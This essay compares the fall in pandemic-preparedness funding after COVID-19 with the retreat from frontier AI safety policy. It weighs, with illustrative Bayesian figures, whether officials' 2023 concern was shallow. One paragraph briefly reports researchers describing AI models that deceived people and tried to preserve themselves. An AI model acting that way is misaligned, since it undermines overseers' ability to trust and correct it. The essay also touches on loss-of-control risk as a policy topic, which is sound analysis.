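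Health ministers have a weak political incentive to prepare for pandemics. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year, it is just under 10% over a five-year term, so about nine ministers in ten would leave office without needing the masks and laboratories they had paid for. Their successors would get the benefit, while voters could see that the ministers had not built a hospital with the money.

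### How the money rose and fell

International health aid peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Much of the 2021 money bought COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so some decline was inevitable. But the 2025 figure was the lowest in about fifteen years, so aid had fallen below its pre-pandemic level. The United States made the largest cuts. Britain also announced in February 2025 that it would reduce its total foreign aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

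Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries build laboratories, train staff and detect outbreaks. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. By the end of 2024 the fund had awarded $885 million in two rounds of grants, about 8% of the estimated need for a single year. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts the necessary investment at around $10 billion a year, compared with pandemic losses in the trillions.

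In the United States, the neglect began under Biden, while his party controlled both houses of Congress. His advisers presented a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021, but the spending bill meant to start funding it never passed the Senate. In March 2022 he asked for $88 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide. That month, House leaders removed $15.6 billion for the COVID-19 response from a spending bill after a dispute over how to pay for it, although the virus was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day.

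Congress created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022. Trump could not abolish the office by order because it exists by law, but by the summer of 2025 he had left it with almost no staff. In March 2025 his health department cancelled about $11.4 billion in grants dating from the pandemic, most of them to state and local health departments. A spokesman said the department would no longer respond to "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". Courts later restored some of the money to states that sued.

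The vaccine contracts followed the same course. In 2024 and January 2025, as bird flu spread among American dairy cows, Biden's health department awarded Moderna $766 million to develop a pandemic influenza vaccine. Moderna was to use mRNA, which gives cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. The same technology was behind its COVID-19 vaccine and had been the fastest way to develop a vaccine in 2020. The department cancelled the award in May 2025. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ended 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. The Trump administration had meanwhile put $500 million into pandemic vaccines made by an older method, which uses whole inactivated viruses, but it abandoned mRNA.

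Britain's record is more mixed. The state put more than £200 million into a vaccine manufacturing centre near Oxford, and its owners sold it to an American company in April 2022, before it opened. The national survey that tested random households for the virus ended in March 2023. But under a ten-year agreement with the government, Moderna has since built a British factory that can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic.

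Britain also held a public inquiry, under the former judge Heather Hallett. Her first report, in July 2024, found that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, an influenza outbreak, and recommended a national exercise at least every three years. The government ran one in the autumn of 2025, its first on that scale since 2016. Hallett's second report followed that November and estimated that locking down a week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Because the inquiry publishes its reports over several years, ministers have to answer questions about preparedness even when no outbreak is in the news. No country has held a comparable inquiry into frontier AI, which has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

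### Order 14148 and the withdrawal from the WHO

Trump revoked Biden's main pandemic orders and his AI order together, in Order 14148. In the White House text, six of the order's 78 items have COVID-19 or the pandemic in their titles. The third item is Biden's January 2021 order on the COVID-19 response and global health security, which had brought back a biodefence team at the National Security Council that Trump had merged into another office in 2018. Another revoked order was about a public health workforce for COVID-19 "and Other Biological Threats", so the revocations went beyond measures for a pandemic that was already over.

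The last of the six, immediately before the AI order, is the oddest. Biden signed it in May 2023 to end the vaccination requirement for federal workers, which Trump's supporters had resented more than almost any other COVID-19 measure. Trump can't have revoked it to bring the requirement back, so whoever compiled the list probably chose at least some items for their subject or author rather than their effect. The list is therefore a poor guide to what anyone thought about a danger. If the AI order's inclusion showed that frontier risk was never serious, the items around it would show the same about COVID-19.

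On the same day Trump signed a separate order to take the United States out of the WHO. He complained that the organisation had mishandled COVID-19, had not reformed itself, was open to political influence and charged the United States too much. He had first given notice in July 2020, but Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. This time the one-year notice period ran out, and the country left on 22 January 2026. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Decisions by the two presidents had changed the country's position on membership three times in five years, much as they changed American policy on frontier AI.

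### What lasted

The most durable results are legal. In June 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments add a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. They came into force in September 2025. The Biden administration had proposed the first amendments in 2022, but the Trump administration rejected the final version in July 2025.

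On 20 May 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the world's first. It is legally binding only on countries that ratify it. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had left the negotiations. The other governments completed the agreement more than three years after public attention to the virus had faded, and three months after the Paris AI summit. But they postponed the hardest question to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, according to the Pan American Health Organization.

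The annex would govern the sharing of pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Suppose a laboratory in Kinshasa finds a new virus and puts its genetic sequence online, and a company in Switzerland uses the sequence to design a vaccine. Congo wants a guarantee that it will receive some of the doses, while the company wants the sequence at once, without negotiating a contract first. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to settle who must sign, when the obligation begins and who holds the samples and data.

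The WHO (2025) first expected the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to be ready in May 2026. In Health Policy Watch's *Critical to Complete Pandemic Agreement by UN Meeting in 2026*, Tedros tells negotiators that the next pandemic is "not a question of if, but when", and that they should finish before the UN's meeting on pandemics that year. They did not finish, and Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year on 22 May. In June, the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) called for the world to "finish what it started". In July, negotiators considered two rival designs, one from the African countries and one from the EU. Both would use binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, but they differ on where materials and data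 should be held and when companies' obligations begin. The Microbiologist reported progress on the text but no agreement on contracts, laboratories or the definition of benefits.

People close to the talks disagreed about how much the delay mattered. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects worried about its effect on the process. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) describes that month's session, which again ended without a text. But some delegates told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that there was no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. They were still working on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The latest target, in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize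 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), is May 2027. The governments have kept meeting and are stuck because they want different things, which does not look much like neglect. Ministers at Seoul began a project to set thresholds for severe AI risk, but they abandoned it in Paris before it got far enough for that kind of argument.

Scientists and health agencies also kept some of what they had learned. The WHO opened a centre for outbreak intelligence in Berlin in 2021. American health officials began testing sewage for the virus in 2020 and were still doing so five years later, although the Trump administration proposed cutting the programme's budget by about four fifths. Vaccine development has become much faster. Before 2020 the fastest vaccine to develop, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine tested in a large trial 326 days after Chinese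 scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and an international programme now aims for 100 days. In early 2025, researchers began a trial of a candidate vaccine four days after Uganda confirmed an outbreak of a form of Ebola that had no licensed vaccine. A health minister who lost interest could not undo this knowledge, but could slow its use by cancelling enough contracts.

### Where the comparison holds

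The two retreats share several causes. Attention fell in both cases, and new office-holders came in. In the United States, the same people acted on both issues on the same day. The benefits of both policies are also invisible when the policies work, because nobody can name the people who didn't die because a laboratory caught an outbreak early or a tester found a flaw in a model before its release.

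Resentment of earlier measures is the most interesting similarity, because in the United States it may link the two directly. Republicans came out of the pandemic angry about compulsory vaccination, closed schools, and officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about the virus. Two Republican-led states sued over the pressure on social media companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing. Trump's complaint about Biden's AI order and Lutnick's about the old AI institute were both about censorship, although neither the order nor the institute had much to do with it. The complaints make more sense as a result of what Republicans had concluded from COVID-19 about how officials use emergencies.

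In the week that Trump signed the accord with AI companies, Vance compared the frenzy about AI, and attempts to regulate it, with the authorities' response to the pandemic, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Lind (2026) had drawn the same parallel a week earlier in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in the online magazine UnHerd. The comparison has some force as a warning about overreaction, since governments kept some COVID-19 restrictions after the case for them had weakened, but it is a poor argument that the danger is imaginary. COVID-19 killed more than 1.2 million Americans, and the vaccines that Trump's first administration paid to speed up saved many others. The comparison therefore leaves open that fear of AI may be justified even where the rules are bad.

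### Where it breaks down

COVID-19 had already killed millions when governments promised to prepare for the next pandemic, whereas the catastrophe officials discussed at Bletchley was a forecast. This difference strengthens the comparison, because if millions of deaths could not keep preparedness funded for five years, nobody should have expected a forecast to hold ministers' attention for two. The difference does matter for estimating the danger, since past pandemics give a rough idea of how often severe ones occur and nothing similar exists for loss of control of AI.

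Industry has opposite incentives in the two fields. Vaccine makers earn money when governments prepare for pandemics, so they lobby for preparedness. AI developers pay for testing and reporting, and after 2023 most lobbied against binding requirements. Governments neglected laboratories and stockpiles even though no comparably rich industry opposed them, so lobbying was not necessary for a retreat. But it may explain why the AI retreat came sooner and why officials gave up legal duties before they gave up testing.

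AI also produces new events much more often than pandemic disease does. Within a few months in 2026, officials had to deal with Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Outbreaks also renew attention, but irregularly, and a distant one may not revive policy. The WHO twice declared an international emergency over mpox between 2022 and 2025. Bird flu infected about 70 Americans and killed one in the year or so before Kennedy's department cancelled the vaccine contract. Frequent alarms could keep frontier risk on the agenda, where pandemic risk has never stayed, or people could get used to them.

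### What neglect can prove

Governments do not always keep acting on dangers that are real and that they sincerely fear. After 2020, the danger of a pandemic was beyond question, and officials had lived through one that nearly killed some of them. They still let much of the preparedness funding lapse. Fading attention to frontier AI therefore does not show that the concern of 2023 was unfounded or insincere.

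A sceptic can reply that officials believed in COVID-19 but never in the next pandemic. The American spokesman's remark about "a non-existent pandemic" fits this reading, because it treats money for health departments only as a response to the last outbreak. Congress's behaviour in 2022 fits it too. Speeches from 2020 and 2021 about future pandemics are no better evidence of belief than the speeches at Bletchley, since leaders made them at the height of the alarm. If the sceptic is right, the neglect of pandemic policy did reflect a lack of belief, and the AI retreat might as well.

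Officials' later actions suggest that the reply is at most partly right. In May 2025, long after the alarm, Trump signed an order restricting research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and his health department was paying for vaccines against viruses that might cause a pandemic. People who do these things expect another pandemic, even if they blame laboratories and distrust mRNA. The British government ran its exercise in a year when it was cutting aid, and diplomats from most of the world were still arguing over laboratory contracts in November 2026. This doesn't prove that every minister believed in the threat, and public bodies tend to carry on from habit, but a minister who thought the next pandemic was a fantasy would have had little reason to start anything new. Congress seems to have believed in the threat but had other priorities.

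The reply also addresses only whether the concern was sincere, not whether the risk is real. Bird flu viruses keep changing regardless of what ministers think of them, and dangerous abilities in AI models would too.

Neglect is evidence that officials were insincere, but only weak evidence. Suppose governments neglect every danger their officials never believed in, and nine in ten of those they sincerely feared. Someone who starts with even odds that officials were sincere, and then learns that they neglected the danger, should lower the probability from 50% to about 47%. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and estimating the real rate would require many more cases than pandemics. If governments instead neglect only half of the dangers they sincerely fear, the probability should fall to 33%. The strength of the argument against the 2023 turn therefore depends on how often governments neglect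 dangers they believe in.

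## Does the retreat prove that the 2023 turn was shallow?

Governments ran down their pandemic defences although few people doubted the danger, so neglect alone is weak evidence of disbelief. Someone who thinks the 2023 turn was shallow can make a more careful argument, which also takes account of what officials knew:

1. Official concern with frontier risk fell sharply in 2024 and 2025.
2. The evidence that frontier AI was dangerous had not weakened by then.
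3. If officials had come to believe in the danger in 2023, and the evidence had not weakened, they would have kept their policies in place.
4. So officials had not come to believe in it in 2023.

The fourth statement does not quite follow from the first three. The first is about concern, which outsiders judge mostly from speeches, while the third is about policies. A government that stopped talking about frontier risk but kept testing for it would fit all three, even if its officials had believed in the danger all along. The fourth follows only if the first also means that officials abandoned their policies.

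### Whether concern fell, or only the talk

The public rhetoric certainly changed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) concludes that the summits' new titles and the institutes' new names each had their own cause, but that they all shifted the main public theme away from checking for catastrophic risk before release.

*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compares an early draft of the Paris summit's statement with the final one. In the draft, governments recalled promising "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' Seoul commitments. In the final text, they only "note" those commitments and no longer mention the international network of safety institutes. Officials who had simply lost interest would usually have left the wording alone, so in Paris, at least, somebody probably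 wanted it weakened.

Governments can talk less about frontier risk without doing less work on it, however. The renamed British institute hired more staff and published more on loss of control, and CAISI kept testing unreleased American models with little public attention. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, argues that Britain changed more than its vocabulary. She notes that the British institute's public pages now refer to "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts". She adds that NIST told scientists working with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

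Most of her examples concern fairness and harm to society, which belong to AI safety in Harris's broad sense more than to frontier risk. A more serious example is that the United States stayed out of the international network's second and third joint testing exercises, although Britain helped to lead them. The two governments had also proposed renaming the network, but the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said, "We are doing science, and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

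Officials therefore expressed less concern in speeches, and the Americans did less joint testing abroad. Officials also gave up Biden's reporting rule and the statutory footing that British ministers had planned for their institute. Testing at home mostly continued. The case that the turn was shallow has to rest on these abandoned legal duties, since anyone who thinks it was deep would need to explain them.

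### Whether the evidence had weakened

A June column in The Japan Times (2025) discussed the apparent paradox that governments were pulling back on safety even as AI advanced and researchers described models that deceived people and tried to preserve themselves. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet made a similar point for RUSI after the Paris summit, adding that developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents.

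The best reason to doubt that the retreat proves the 2023 turn was shallow comes from Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who takes the risks seriously. Two months before the Paris summit, Leicht (2024) described a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. Advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid to politicians, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and press reports. When studies then found that existing models gave limited help with biological weapons, the advocates lost credibility. For an official who had heard the alarming version, the evidence really had weakened, because the danger had grown more slowly than expected even though models were still improving.

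The absence of a disaster may have had the same effect. Two years without one should count heavily against an adviser who predicted a catastrophe within eighteen months, and hardly at all against one who thought it unlikely but possible. Sunak had publicly taken the second position, so the lack of a disaster by 2025 did not contradict him.

Some leaders may have revised their view of open-source models. Linda Griffin of Mozilla says in Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* that such models had been "framed as a risk" a year earlier and that leaders now saw openness as essential to safety. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so she had reason to see it that way. But neither Washington nor London cited evidence of a smaller danger to justify dropping its legal duties, and Kyle told Parliament that the most worrying abilities were rising. The claim that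 the evidence had not weakened is therefore fairly well supported, except in the case of officials whom advocates had alarmed too much about biology.

### Competition and DeepSeek

The weakest step is the claim that believers would have kept their policies, because people can stop acting on a belief they still hold. A smoker who quits in January after a friend's cancer diagnosis and starts again in March has no new evidence that smoking is safer, and he probably still believes that it kills. He started again because he wants a cigarette more than he did in January, or because his friend's illness is no longer on his mind.

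Governments also had new reasons to want fewer rules. Kraus gives the fullest published list, which includes Trump's election, rivalry with China, lobbying, and growing proof that AI could make money. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual revenue, and four American developers had won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Governments therefore had more to lose by restricting AI, but none of this was evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

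France is Kraus's clearest example. The French government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, investors put €105 million into Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Macron was president throughout, so France changed its priorities under the same leader, a year before Trump's re-election.

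The American change began too early for DeepSeek to explain it, although that is a more popular explanation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump had promised the repeal more than a year before. Meyer (2025) reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that American shares lost over $1 trillion in value the following Monday. Sacks wrote only then that the model proved Trump "right to rescind the Biden EO". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his complaint that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

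DeepSeek may still have affected later events. Both Hersey and Tech Brew described it as part of the background to the Paris summit. Its effect on policy was mixed, though. Trump called it a "wake-up call" but also welcomed the prospect of spending less on AI. CSET reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded by asking for tighter export controls. Hawley also introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, which the Internet Governance Project (2025) criticised as a threat to open-source software. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* denied that DeepSeek was a turning point in the rivalry. DeepSeek gave people who already wanted fewer rules a better argument rather than changing their minds.

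A sceptic can argue that officials never believed much in the danger if they gave way as soon as acting on it required sacrifice, but this depends on what "believe" means. A minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand believes in the danger, and may still decide that a licensing law is not worth losing a data centre. If "believe" means holding a conviction strong enough to outweigh investment and rivalry with China, then believers would have kept their policies. But in that case the retreat shows only that officials lacked a conviction that strong, which Sunak had never professed.

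### The people who left office

Most of the politicians who led the 2023 turn had lost office by February 2025, so a later change in their governments' policies does not necessarily reveal what they believed. In the US, the argument that the turn was shallow judges Biden's officials by the conduct of Trump's. Basu describes Trump as an enthusiast for faster AI development "from the start", so Trump's repeal of Biden's order cannot show what Harris thought in London.

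A good reply is that sincere conviction should have left defenders behind, in the agencies or in the party that lost. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht finds few. He saw little response from Democrats to Vance's speech in Paris and few efforts to protect the AI Safety Institute. No prominent Democrat, he writes, had campaigned on the party's record of regulating AI. Republicans punished frontier safety for its association with Democrats, who did not care enough to defend it.

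This is evidence that the Democrats' concern was shallow, and it is better evidence than the repeal because it involves the same party. It is still ambiguous, because a defeated party tends to talk about what voters care about, and few voters rank AI among their top concerns.

Britain is a clearer test, because Labour ministers inherited the Conservative programme and mostly kept it. In another commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Yet Kyle renamed the institute and then said nothing more about giving it a legal footing. If he meant those words, he is a counterexample to the claim that people who believe in the risk keep their policies on it. If he didn't, officials were still making strong statements about loss of control in 2025, when they had little to gain from it.

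### Attention as a route to belief

In this argument, attention and belief are also rival explanations of 2023, although people usually come to believe things by paying attention to them. Someone who learns at a cousin's funeral that heart disease runs in the family will think about it less a few months later, but will still know it.

Leicht's account of how advocates persuaded officials shows this happening. After ChatGPT, politicians urgently wanted to understand AI and knew that they didn't. The experts who could explain it were often worried about it, so their explanations came with warnings. Leicht attributes the British institute and the Bletchley summit largely to Sunak's repeated meetings with such people. By 2025, he writes, politicians knew more about AI and thought they knew even more than they did, so there was less demand for a neutral expert and the warnings sounded like ordinary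 lobbying.

If Leicht is right, Sunak may have been sincere. But a belief taken from the first adviser an official hears is easier for the next adviser to dislodge than one the official has tested against objections. This is the most plausible sense in which the 2023 turn could have been shallow. The test is what survived after other advisers had made their case, so the outcome of the retreat matters more than the fall in attention.

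### How commentators have read the retreat

Campos and Touzet called what they saw in Paris a possible "AI safety winter", recalling the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when funding for AI research dried up and later returned. They expected it to end. They saw promise in early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, and thought Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement might show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. That was a generous reading, since British officials also had reasons to stay close to Washington.

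Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted underestimating how fast political priorities were changing, and thought that a major security incident might make AI risk salient again. Nine months later, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition might explain the loss of interest. Whittlestone recommended drafting rules in advance for when interest returned. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did revive attention, as they had expected an incident could. But officials' interest can come and go whether their underlying belief is strong or weak, so these accounts don't settle whether the 2023 turn was shallow.

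In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, welcomes the change. He separates two kinds of danger that frontier-risk framing had combined, regarding chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as real risks that someone has to manage in the model itself, and extinction through loss of control as a speculative distraction. MacCarthy says officials in 2023 believed in the real risks but were partly placating people who feared extinction. He wants government testing to continue, praises the institutes' joint assessments of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and hopes that testers will not neglect bias. He also regrets that Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, because signing would have confirmed that governments had set aside the fear of extinction.

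MacCarthy's distinction improves the argument. Officials in both countries kept looking for weapons and hacking abilities, so the retreat is hardly evidence that they had never believed in those dangers. It is better evidence that they had never believed in loss of control, which Lutnick left off CAISI's list and Kyle left out of his press release. Still, the British institute kept researching loss of control, and MacCarthy's judgement that the danger was far-fetched looks much weaker after the break-ins of 2026.

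Others thought the consensus thin from the beginning. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote shortly after Bletchley that the declaration was "relatively thin on detail", though he still thought the summit had moved the world forward, as Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* records. A text that 28 governments can sign will usually be vague, whatever any one of them believes. In a 2024 article, Leicht attributed the weakness to politics. He thought the policy window had been too small for what advocates attempted, and that they should have used it to build testing institutes instead of provoking organised opposition with early regulation. On that view, opposition made the duties fragile, and the institutes lasted because they met little of it.

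### The retreat as evidence, with numbers

Some sincere believers do abandon their policies, so one can say only that sincere believers would *probably* have kept theirs. The retreat therefore makes it more likely that the 2023 concern was shallow, but does not prove it.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that American concern in 2023 was shallow or real. Suppose also that the chance of a retreat was 90% if the concern was shallow, and 70% if it was real but a hostile new government took office, since such a government would usually undo its predecessor's work anyway. Among 100 countries of each kind, 90 with shallow concern and 70 with real concern would retreat. The shallow ones make up 56% of those 160 countries, so seeing a retreat raises the probability that the concern was shallow by only six percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

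The figures in the table are invented, but they show which kinds of observation would move the odds further.

| What one observes | Likelihood if concern was shallow | Likelihood if concern was real | Chance that it was shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retreat after hostile successors take office | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A retreat while the same officials stay in office | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| A retreat after hostile successors, while testing grows out of public view | 90% × 30% | 70% × 80% | 33% |
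| A retreat after hostile successors, and private messages from 2023 that call the concern a show | 90% × 20% | 70% × 2% | 93% |

A retreat by the same people who made the 2023 turn would be much stronger evidence that it was shallow, but neither Britain nor the United States offers a clear case, because Sunak and Biden had both left office. Macron stayed, but his officials had already been sceptical of frontier risk. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission throughout, and her Commission refused to delay the rules for frontier models when companies asked it to.

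Growth in little-noticed testing points the other way, and Britain comes close to that case. The 80% may be too high for the United States, because a government hostile enough to repeal an order might also close the testing body. The 30% allows for testing bodies that carry on from habit.

Commentators disagree about what caused the American return to testing in 2026, so it is weaker evidence of belief in the danger than it looks. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) treats it as a typical case of an administration tearing something down, discovering that it was necessary and rebuilding a worse version. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". If he was right, the return to testing is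 weak evidence of anyone's view of the danger. Even on Techdirt's reading, it shows only what Trump's officials had learnt by 2026, not what Biden's officials believed in 2023.

Private records from 2023 could be the most informative evidence. A message in which a minister calls Bletchley a show for the press would be perhaps ten times as likely if the concern was shallow as if it was not. At that ratio, finding one would raise the chance that the concern was shallow from 56% to 93%. A minute showing that ministers asked for test results they never meant to publish would lower that chance. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry obtained thousands of ministers' and officials' private messages, but nobody has yet collected such records for frontier AI.
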